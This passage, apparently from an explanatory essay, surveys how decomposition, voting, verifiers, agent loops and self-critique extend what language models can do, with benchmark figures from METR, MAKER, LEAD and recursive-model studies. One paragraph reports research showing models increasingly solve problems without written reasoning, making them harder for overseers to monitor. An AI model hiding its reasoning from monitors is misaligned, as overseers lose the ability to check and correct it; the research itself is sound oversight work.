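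Occasional slips don't explain all the failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts another of the original findings, that models wrote much less reasoning once the puzzles became too large for them. Slips alone wouldn't make a model stop early. The models may have given up, either because they couldn't find the solution or because listing every move looked impractical. The same paper points out that some of the original River Crossing puzzles, in which a boat of limited size has to carry a group across a river, had no solution.

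*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tried a different answer format for the Tower of Hanoi. It asked several leading models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, which has 32,767 moves. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the models may have been recalling a standard program, since programming textbooks often include the puzzle. The result shows that a short one-shot answer can solve a problem with thousands of steps if a computer then carries them out, but not that the models could carry out all the steps themselves.

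The *Comment* also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move. In Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks, solutions are much shorter, but there are many possible moves at each point. Finding the shortest solution is also NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. A model can therefore make 100 correct moves in Hanoi and still fail on a planning puzzle with a shorter solution.

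A workflow with separate calls for each move later completed more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error, so even on that puzzle, length alone does not determine whether a model fails.

### Longer tasks in 2026

The evaluation organization METR measures the length of realistic tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

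By 2025, METR had found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, as Sinha and colleagues note. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November models were still improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure.

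METR gives each model tools and runs it in an agent loop, so its results don't measure one-shot answers. The trend shows how fast models improve when they work this way, but not how much of their success comes from the loop. METR does note that agents often write code in one go where a person would work through several versions.

METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many separate parts. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand parallel calls could handle them. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

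Results on individual tasks don't fit a constant step accuracy. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if every task had the same step accuracy and differed only in length, it should have succeeded about half the time on each task close to that length. Instead, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the difference between success and failure therefore depends on what the task requires. Simply running the model again could change the outcome only on the tasks with mixed results.

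Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the models barely rose as tasks lengthened from 2 minutes to 30, but rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

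Models have also become much better at answering without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), because overseers can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while the earlier models solved problems that take them at most about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and appear in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

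OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when the base model is better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes its input through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which allows more steps in sequence. If the number of loops is fixed, the theorems still apply, but the limit is higher. If the number can grow with the length of the problem, the theorems' assumption of fixed depth no longer holds.

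### What still limits a single call

The six-word limit and the length at which a running total went wrong were therefore specific to the models of 2025. A model can now do a good deal of work before it writes anything, and far more if it reasons in writing. There is still a theoretical limit on what a network of fixed depth can compute when it answers immediately, but a single call with reasoning can exceed that limit.

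A single call still has to fit its reasoning and answer into a limited space. If each Tower of Hanoi move takes ten tokens, a million-token context has room for 100,000 moves, enough for 16 disks but not 17. The chance of an error also grows with length unless the model is perfectly accurate or catches its own mistakes.

The model also can't get new information from outside during the call. In METR's debugging example, the second problem shows up only after someone makes the first fix and runs the program.

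## How does splitting a task into steps make long tasks solvable?

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and giving each to its own call. It can help when small errors add up or when the intermediate work no longer fits in one context. A call that carries out one step needs only the information for that step, and a program can repeat the call with little extra compute if the answer looks doubtful. But someone has to work out how to divide the task, and every division adds a place where information can get lost.

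### Early methods

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a method with two kinds of prompt. The first shows the model how to break a problem into easier ones, and the second shows it how to solve them in order. In one test, SCAN, the model translates commands into sequences of actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) works through the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model breaks it into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates the first of these, and a program adds the answer to the prompt before requesting the next translation.

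*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 16.7% with a standard prompt and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting on a version of SCAN that tests new combinations of familiar words. Step-by-step reasoning in a single output scored only 16%, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). But SCAN suits least-to-most prompting unusually well. A grammar of 20 rules generates its commands, so eight worked examples were enough to show the model how to divide them. An ordinary script also expanded the model's compact notation into the final list of actions. On another task, joining the last letters of a list of words, accuracy with least-to-most prompting fell from 94.0% to 74.0% as the lists grew.

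*Decomposed Prompting* (2022) gives each kind of subtask its own prompt, and a subtask can be a smaller version of the whole task. To reverse a list, the program can keep halving it or remove one item at a time. The second method stayed more accurate on long lists but needed more calls. For joining letters, two ways of dividing the task gave identical scores.

### One call per move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined decomposition with a vote on every step. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. Every prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current positions of the disks and this strategy:

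- If the previous move did not move disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1.

For each move, the program does the following:

1. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns a move and the positions that result from it.
2. It discards the output if it is too long or in the wrong format, and calls the model again.
3. Otherwise it counts the output as one vote for that exact move and those exact positions.
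4. It repeats these steps until one answer has k more votes than any other.
5. It records the winning move and puts the winning positions into the prompt for the next one.

The calls for each move form an ensemble, and the moves follow one another in a chain. No call reads any earlier reasoning, so the model's past mistakes can't build up in the context. In the running-total experiment, past mistakes in the context made later ones more likely.

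### Why splitting and voting need each other

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any order of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If every vote in it were reversed, the wrong answer would end up k ahead. The first order is always (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, so those are the odds that the right answer wins. Its probability of winning is therefore

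1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a task has s steps and each call carries out m of them, the right answer has to win s/m votes in a row. The probability of finishing without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

(For calls with several steps, the formula assumes that the right answer competes with one particular answer that has a single wrong step, so the odds in each vote stay the same.)

With p = 0.998 and one step per call, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

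| Lead needed, k | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 2,097 | about 1 in 10^912 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 99.2% |

Splitting the task without voting therefore leaves practically no chance of success. Raising k by one divides the expected number of wrong moves by about 500, so a task 500 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger. With k = 3, the program needs just over three votes per move on average.

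Voting on long outputs fails for a different reason. An output counts towards the right answer only if all m of its steps are correct, which becomes rare as m grows. Compared with one step per call, the cost rises by a factor of about p^−(m − 1):

| Steps per call, m | Cost factor at p = 0.998 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | about 5 × 10^8 |

At this step accuracy, the formula gives "maximal" decomposition, the method's first component, little advantage over calls of 100 steps. Longer calls would also save money by sending the instructions less often. But the formula assumes that step accuracy stays the same throughout a long output, and Sinha and colleagues found that it can fall sharply.

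As with voting on whole answers, the right answer has to be the most common one, but here that must hold at every step.

### The million-move run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured each model's error rate on a random selection of moves. They then calculated the lead it would need for a 95% chance of a perfect run, and what that run would cost. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* includes these estimates:

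| Model | Error rate per move | Lead needed, k | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, temperature 0.1 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |

The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, because the service offering the cheaper GPT-OSS-20B was less reliable. The first vote on each move used temperature zero and the rest used 0.1.

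The program discarded outputs longer than 750 tokens. In a check on longer outputs, the error rate rose from around 1 in 1,000 to around 1 in 10 for outputs over about 700 tokens, usually because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. The format check also rejected any answer that didn't list each of the 20 disks exactly once. Some of the reliability came from ordinary code that caught impossible positions, rather than from the vote.

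Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked whether the model tended to repeat its errors by running it twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves. It got none of them wrong both times. This suggests that repeated errors are rare on typical moves, but the test could easily miss a few unusually hard ones. If 20 of the million moves were hard, a random sample of 10,000 would include none of them about 80% of the time.

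The full run contained some shared errors. When the researchers included long and badly formatted outputs, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two that independent errors would produce. Discarding those outputs removed some of the shared errors.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The right answer moved disk 2, but two wrong answers moved disk 13. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published examples the model read one peg from the wrong end. The two wrong answers named the same move but gave different positions, so the program counted them separately. If it had compared only the moves, it would have added their votes together. The right answer still won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. But if the misreading had been common enough to win the vote, the run would have failed about 1% of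 the way through.

### Could a single agent have done it?

Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", by analogy with quantum advantage, and say that a single-agent system could not solve the problem. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from Cognizant, whose lab led the work, likewise claims that no single-agent model can achieve the result.

This is true of a one-shot answer that lists every move, because the list would not fit in a million-token context. But MAKER's agents are all the same model with the same instructions. A single agent that voted on each move and then cleared its context would make exactly the same calls. The gain comes from the fresh contexts and the votes, whether we call this one agent or a million.

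The analogy with quantum advantage is also misleading, because quantum advantage is measured against the best methods for an ordinary computer. The best ordinary method here is a program of a few lines, and *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* found that models could write one for 15 disks. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code can solve the puzzle. They use the puzzle to test whether models can follow clear instructions for a very long time, and it's a good test of that.

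The task is well suited to this method, though. The researchers supplied the strategy, although they say it is the one that models most often suggest, and Cognizant itself calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan". A short list describes everything the next call needs to know. Each move has exactly one right answer, so correct votes always match.

### When a few steps are much harder

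Voting is also well suited to the errors that models make in the Tower of Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for a 10-disk version with shuffled labels and had them list the moves in a single output. Their failures were consistent with a gradual build-up of small random errors, the kind that voting removes.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on a puzzle where the errors are less evenly spread. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player has to swap the two groups. Checkers can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. The prompt again contained the strategy. The longest version tested takes 323 moves, compared with MAKER's million.

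Giving each move its own call generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. It also generally beat repeated restarts, in which the model made as many moves as it could before starting again from the latest position. GPT-5.2 was an exception and did better with restarts on larger puzzles. Adding a vote that required a lead of three helped with some sizes of the puzzle but not others:

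| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Separate calls | Separate calls with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

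With voting, GPT-5.2 always failed at 255 moves but nearly always succeeded at 288, so length can't explain the failures. The models were almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting made errors on those few moves more likely, and because each call received only the current position, later calls couldn't detect earlier mistakes.

Most of o4-mini's errors came from writing down the new position rather than choosing the move. Both models tended to drop or add a checker when they copied a long row of one colour. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes copying easier. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this. How a program writes down the information passed between calls may therefore matter as much as where it divides the task.

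The LEAD method gives the calls slightly more context. It first draws several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It keeps only the outputs that reproduce the move already made, and each counts as one vote on the disputed move. On the hardest move of the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

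The extra context required many more tokens. With 13 checkers per side, o4-mini used about 0.5 million tokens per solution with separate calls, 1.5 million with voting and 7.0 million with LEAD. The hard moves also differed between models, so a vote among several models might get some of them right, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't try that either.

### Dividing a long input

Decomposition can also help when the input is long. In a recursive language model (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the prompt never goes directly into the main model's context. A program stores the prompt as a variable and gives the model its length and opening text. The model then writes code that searches the prompt, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. The code stores the results in other variables, so they don't fill the main model's context either.

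Zhang and colleagues compared this with a single call to GPT-5, which can read 272,000 tokens. GPT-5 also wrote the code for the recursive versions, and the smaller GPT-5 mini handled the pieces. One version could run code but couldn't make further calls, which separates the effect of the code from the effect of dividing the work:

| Task | Input length in tokens | One call | Code only | Code and calls on pieces |
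|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA: questions about a large codebase | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: answers spread over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG: label nearly every entry, then count | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: compare nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from using code to search text that was often too long for one call. Calls on the pieces added only 3 or 4 points. They mattered much more on OOLONG, where each entry must be interpreted before it can be counted, which keyword searches can't do. The OOLONG inputs fit in GPT-5's context, so lack of space doesn't explain why the single call did worse. The recursive version cost about three times as much as the single call, at $0.43 per question against $0.14.

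A call that handles one piece of a task can also split that piece further. Three levels of this recursion raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs to 76.0. With Qwen3-Coder, a second level lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and more levels gave it more chances to do so.

Wang (2026) ran a small replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink*, with 20 questions per setting. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG with one call, 60.0% with one level of recursion and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% with one call and 42.1% with one level of recursion, but according to Wang's notes, it had found the answers in its single calls and lost the marks for writing long explanations instead of using the required format. On a simple search for one phrase in a long text, both models scored 100% with a single call and did worse with recursion. Two levels of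 recursion also increased DeepSeek's time per question from 3.6 seconds to 344.5.

Wang's inputs were at most about 65,000 tokens, so the models had less to gain from dividing them. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini's score on a harder version of OOLONG rose from 14% to 38%, again at about three times the cost of a single call.

### Finding the split

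*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem can be broken down recursively in a way that needs exponentially less context than solving it in one sequence. But the proof doesn't show how a model can find a good breakdown for a new problem, or guarantee that the model will carry out the steps correctly.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice of split can matter. They gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems, each made of smaller problems that depend on one another:

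| Subject | One call | Recursive model | Recursive model with hints on how to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

Without hints, the recursive model did far worse than a single call on mathematics and computer science. With them, it did better in every subject. The model could therefore do much of the work once it knew how to divide it, but it often failed to find the division itself. (The large gains in logic and chess may owe more to running code than to the separate calls.)

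In a small test on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues also had the model choose how to split the task. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and further calls voted on the proposals and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But schoolbooks teach ways to split a multiplication, so the test doesn't show that a model could find a split for an unfamiliar problem. The paper leaves open whether some important tasks have no usable split, or have one that nobody could find in a reasonable time.

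Each step also has to pass on the information the next one needs. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) divides simulated household tasks between an explorer, which finds an object, and an executor, which handles it. The explorer can report, for example, that an egg is on the countertop, and the executor needs little else. In an online shopping task, the call that searches has to summarize the products, prices and options for the call that makes the purchase. If the summary leaves out a detail the buyer cares about, the second call can't recover it.

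Smaller steps aren't always better. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that covers robots as well as language models, concludes that no single depth of decomposition suits every task. A robot's low-level controller can't manage subtasks that are too large, while ones that are too small take too much effort to coordinate.

Some systems split tasks in ways that make errors easier to catch. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) divides a task into units that several agents can complete independently, so that their outputs can be compared by vote. *Maestro Order* (2026) splits a task only if its planner is confident that it can check each part and that the parts are either independent or follow a clear order. Otherwise it solves the task whole and checks the result, because unchecked parts would only add places where it could fail.

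In some tasks, such as debugging a complex system, not all the steps are known in advance. For these, *Maestro Order* describes a method that solves one part, checks the result and then revises the rest of the plan.

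## What do tools and checking add that more samples cannot?

Later calls in an agent loop can use facts that didn't exist when the task began, such as the result of a test run. The calls in a vote can't do this because they all get the same prompt. Tools can also check candidate answers, so a program can keep a right answer even if the model rarely gives it.

### Where new information enters

Suppose the auth.ts repair goes less smoothly than it did in Anthropic's example, and the first edit fixes only two of the three failing tests:

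| Call | What the model requests | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Three failures, with error messages |
| 2 | Read auth.ts and its test file | The text of both files |
| 3 | Edit auth.ts and rerun the tests | Two passes and one failure, with a new error message |
| 4 | Make a second edit and rerun the tests | Three passes |
| 5 | No tool; the model reports that the bug is fixed | Nothing |

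Everything in the last column comes from outside the model. A careful programmer could have pasted the first two results into the original prompt, but the new error message after call 3 didn't exist until the model made its edit, so the original prompt couldn't have included it.

With enough samples, a vote on a question x settles on the answer with the highest P(answer | x). Once a tool or check adds an observation o to the prompt, the next call samples from P(answer | x, o), which may have a different most probable answer. For example, a model that attributes a bug to the test file 70% of the time when given only the bug description may attribute it to auth.ts when also given an error message that points to a line there.

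### Selecting with a verifier

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model call. If it never makes a mistake, the program succeeds whenever at least one of its k samples is right. All k are wrong with probability (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance that one sample is right, so the program succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

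With q = 0.1, selection and voting move in opposite directions:

| Samples | Perfect verifier | Vote between two options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.0004% |
| 50 | 99.5% | practically zero |

On the earlier test with 60 easier and 40 harder questions, seven votes scored 64.9%. Seven samples and a perfect verifier would score 96.7%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem to measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tried selecting a final answer by majority voting or with a reward model, but over the same range this improved accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 samples, a right answer was nearly always among them,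 but both methods often failed to select it.

Coverage can't rise if the model has practically no chance of being right. None of the Pythia models, an older family with up to 12 billion parameters, solved any problem from a set of programming contests in 10,000 attempts. Gemma-2B's coverage on the same set rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, which still left most of the problems unsolved.

Brown and colleagues also tested SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from public software projects, where each sample was a whole run of an agent loop. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2, coverage rose from 15.9% with one run to 56% with 250. Five DeepSeek runs per bug fixed 29.6% of the bugs, compared with 26.7% for one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the cost. A bug counts as fixed in these figures if any run passes the benchmark's own tests, but a programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests for choosing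 among the runs.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability ε. A sample is right and accepted with probability q, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − q)ε. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

q / (q + (1 − q)ε)

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula, so a program that retries until the verifier accepts something can't exceed this accuracy, however long it runs:

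| Chance that one sample is right | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 69.0% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 16.8% |

The same test suite is much less trustworthy on problems that are hard for the model. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect and confirms it on mathematics problems. When human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted, a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts.

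*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the cap on two sets of short programming tasks. It used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge correctness. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several models, this happened so often that even unlimited attempts could not match a single call to GPT-4o.

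The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false acceptance. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for computation. The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. On a problem with q = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, another attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct program and about a 5% chance of a false acceptance. If the penalty for a false acceptance equals the value of a correct program, it is better to stop.

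Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by models. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied model-written tests on programming tasks whose prompts contained a false premise. A program used the tests to choose among 64 candidate solutions. With 30 tests instead of 5, it missed an available correct solution just as often on one benchmark and only 2.6 percentage points less often on another. The tests and the solutions shared the same mistake, so errors were again correlated, this time between the answer and the check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore measures a verifier's errors, including the correlation between repeated checks, before deciding how to split a budget between sampling and checking.

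### Is it the feedback or the extra attempt?

A failed test can tell a program to try again, and its output can tell the model what went wrong. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated these two uses. Three small Qwen models wrote short Python functions, and whenever a function failed its tests, the model had up to eight more attempts. The four conditions differed only in what the retry prompt added to the original task:

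| Added to the retry prompt | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they started afresh, and the differences for the 7B model could be due to chance. Showing a model the test output had no measurable benefit over telling it only that its attempt had failed. Every condition still looks like a success compared with a single call, because the first attempts had scored 56.6%, 59.8% and 70.9%.

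Verma attributes this to anchoring. The models wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries when the prompt contained the failed one, and in 2% to 14% when it didn't. This resembles the self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment.

The harm shrank as the models' first attempts improved, which suggests that stronger models may gain from feedback. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) had already found that repair did not always beat the same number of fresh samples, especially when that number was small. In *VisualCoding* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to solve visual puzzles. With the same number of candidates, feedback from running earlier ones raised its score slightly, from 73.5% to 75.9% on one benchmark and from 46.0% to 46.6% on another.

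For a short function, the prompt already contains most of what the model needs, but to fix a bug in a large project, the model first has to find the relevant code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents repair 200 such bugs with and without permission to run the project's code. Claude Code fixed 63.5% without permission and 65.5% with it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fixed 73.5% and 74.0%. The differences were not statistically significant, though a sample of this size could miss a benefit of a few percentage points. Forbidding execution cut Claude Code's token use by more than half.

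Lin and colleagues compared two agent loops, not a loop with a one-shot answer, so their result doesn't show that the loop is useless. Even without running anything, the agents could get new information by searching the project and reading its files. Lin and colleagues also note that tasks such as speeding up a program may depend more on running it.

The agents' own tests were often poor verifiers. Claude Code tested its repair in 80 cases where it failed to fix the bug in either condition, and its tests passed at some point in 65 of them. Codex's tests passed at some point in all 52 of its corresponding cases. On bugs that Claude Code did fix, about half of the test runs it made before its first edit gave no useful clue to the bug's location.

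Agents can also keep checking for too long. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) followed a Qwen model on similar bugs and found that the model ran another 18 commands on average after its first passing test. In at least 80% of those runs, it then submitted the repair it already had.

### Plain retrying against elaborate agents

Comparing a complex agent with a single call gives the agent credit for its extra attempts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, therefore compared published coding agents with simple retrying. Their "retry" program called GPT-4 up to five times and stopped when the code passed the example tests supplied with the task. "Warming" did the same but raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way. All the systems in the table used GPT-4 on the 164 short tasks of HumanEval:

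| System | Accuracy | Cost of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB, which debugs the program step by step | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion, which writes reflections on its failures | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS, which searches over many alternative programs | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best agent at less than half the cost. But one call solved nearly 90% of the tasks, which left little room for improvement. Kapoor and colleagues said that debugging and reflection might still help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

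Better evidence on those tasks was available by 2026. A coding model's harness is the software around it, including its instructions, tools and context management. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, as roughly 100 lines of code with a single loop and a single tool. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared it with two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, on SWE-bench Verified. Across four models and more than 400 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13%, but so did rerunning the same harness.

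There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with another. Liu and Han also cite studies in which harnesses differed by more than 20 points, though in one of those studies the same harness went from 19.1% to 73.4% when the researchers connected it to the benchmark properly. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found differences of at most 8 points in success rate but a 40-fold difference in token use.

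The 2024 finding still largely holds as a warning about elaborate designs, but it no longer supports one-shot answers. Even mini-SWE-agent, now the simple baseline, is a full agent loop that reads files and runs commands.

### Self-critique without outside feedback

A model can also check its own answers without tests or other outside facts. Revision then helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a second pass fixes 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 3% of its right ones. The second pass gains 2 percentage points and loses 2.7, so accuracy falls even though the pass fixes a much larger share of wrong answers than it spoils of right ones.

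*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their performance sometimes got worse when they tried. Most models at that time had not been trained in long written reasoning, which often includes self-correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that when errors were planted in models' reasoning, the models often corrected them within the same output, even without special training for long reasoning.

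When reasoning models recheck their answers unprompted, accuracy seems to improve only a little. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that the text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could improve their own answers to 1,000 problems, many of them essays and legal questions. Over five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers instead told the models which requirements they had missed, most of the large ones scored above 90%. Those hints came from the same checklist used to grade the answers, so the models knew almost exactly what to add. The comparison still suggests that the models had more trouble finding faults in their answers than fixing them.

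If that is right, self-critique should work best where faults are easy to find. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this with SAT problems, in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. A solution can be hard to find, but checking one only takes going through the formula. The researchers also used BBEH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam:

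| Model and task | First answer | After revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
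| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On SAT, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the other tasks, they made many changes in both directions. DeepSeek's gain on Humanity's Last Exam may partly reflect a very low starting point, since random guessing among five options would also score 20%. The table shows that a second pass can help, but Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with using the same number of calls for fresh samples, so we can't conclude that revision is the best use of a second call.

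### The Mathematical Olympiad pipeline

Much larger gains came from a workflow for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which each of the six problems requires a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model for every role and switched off web search, code and all other tools. The pipeline works like this:

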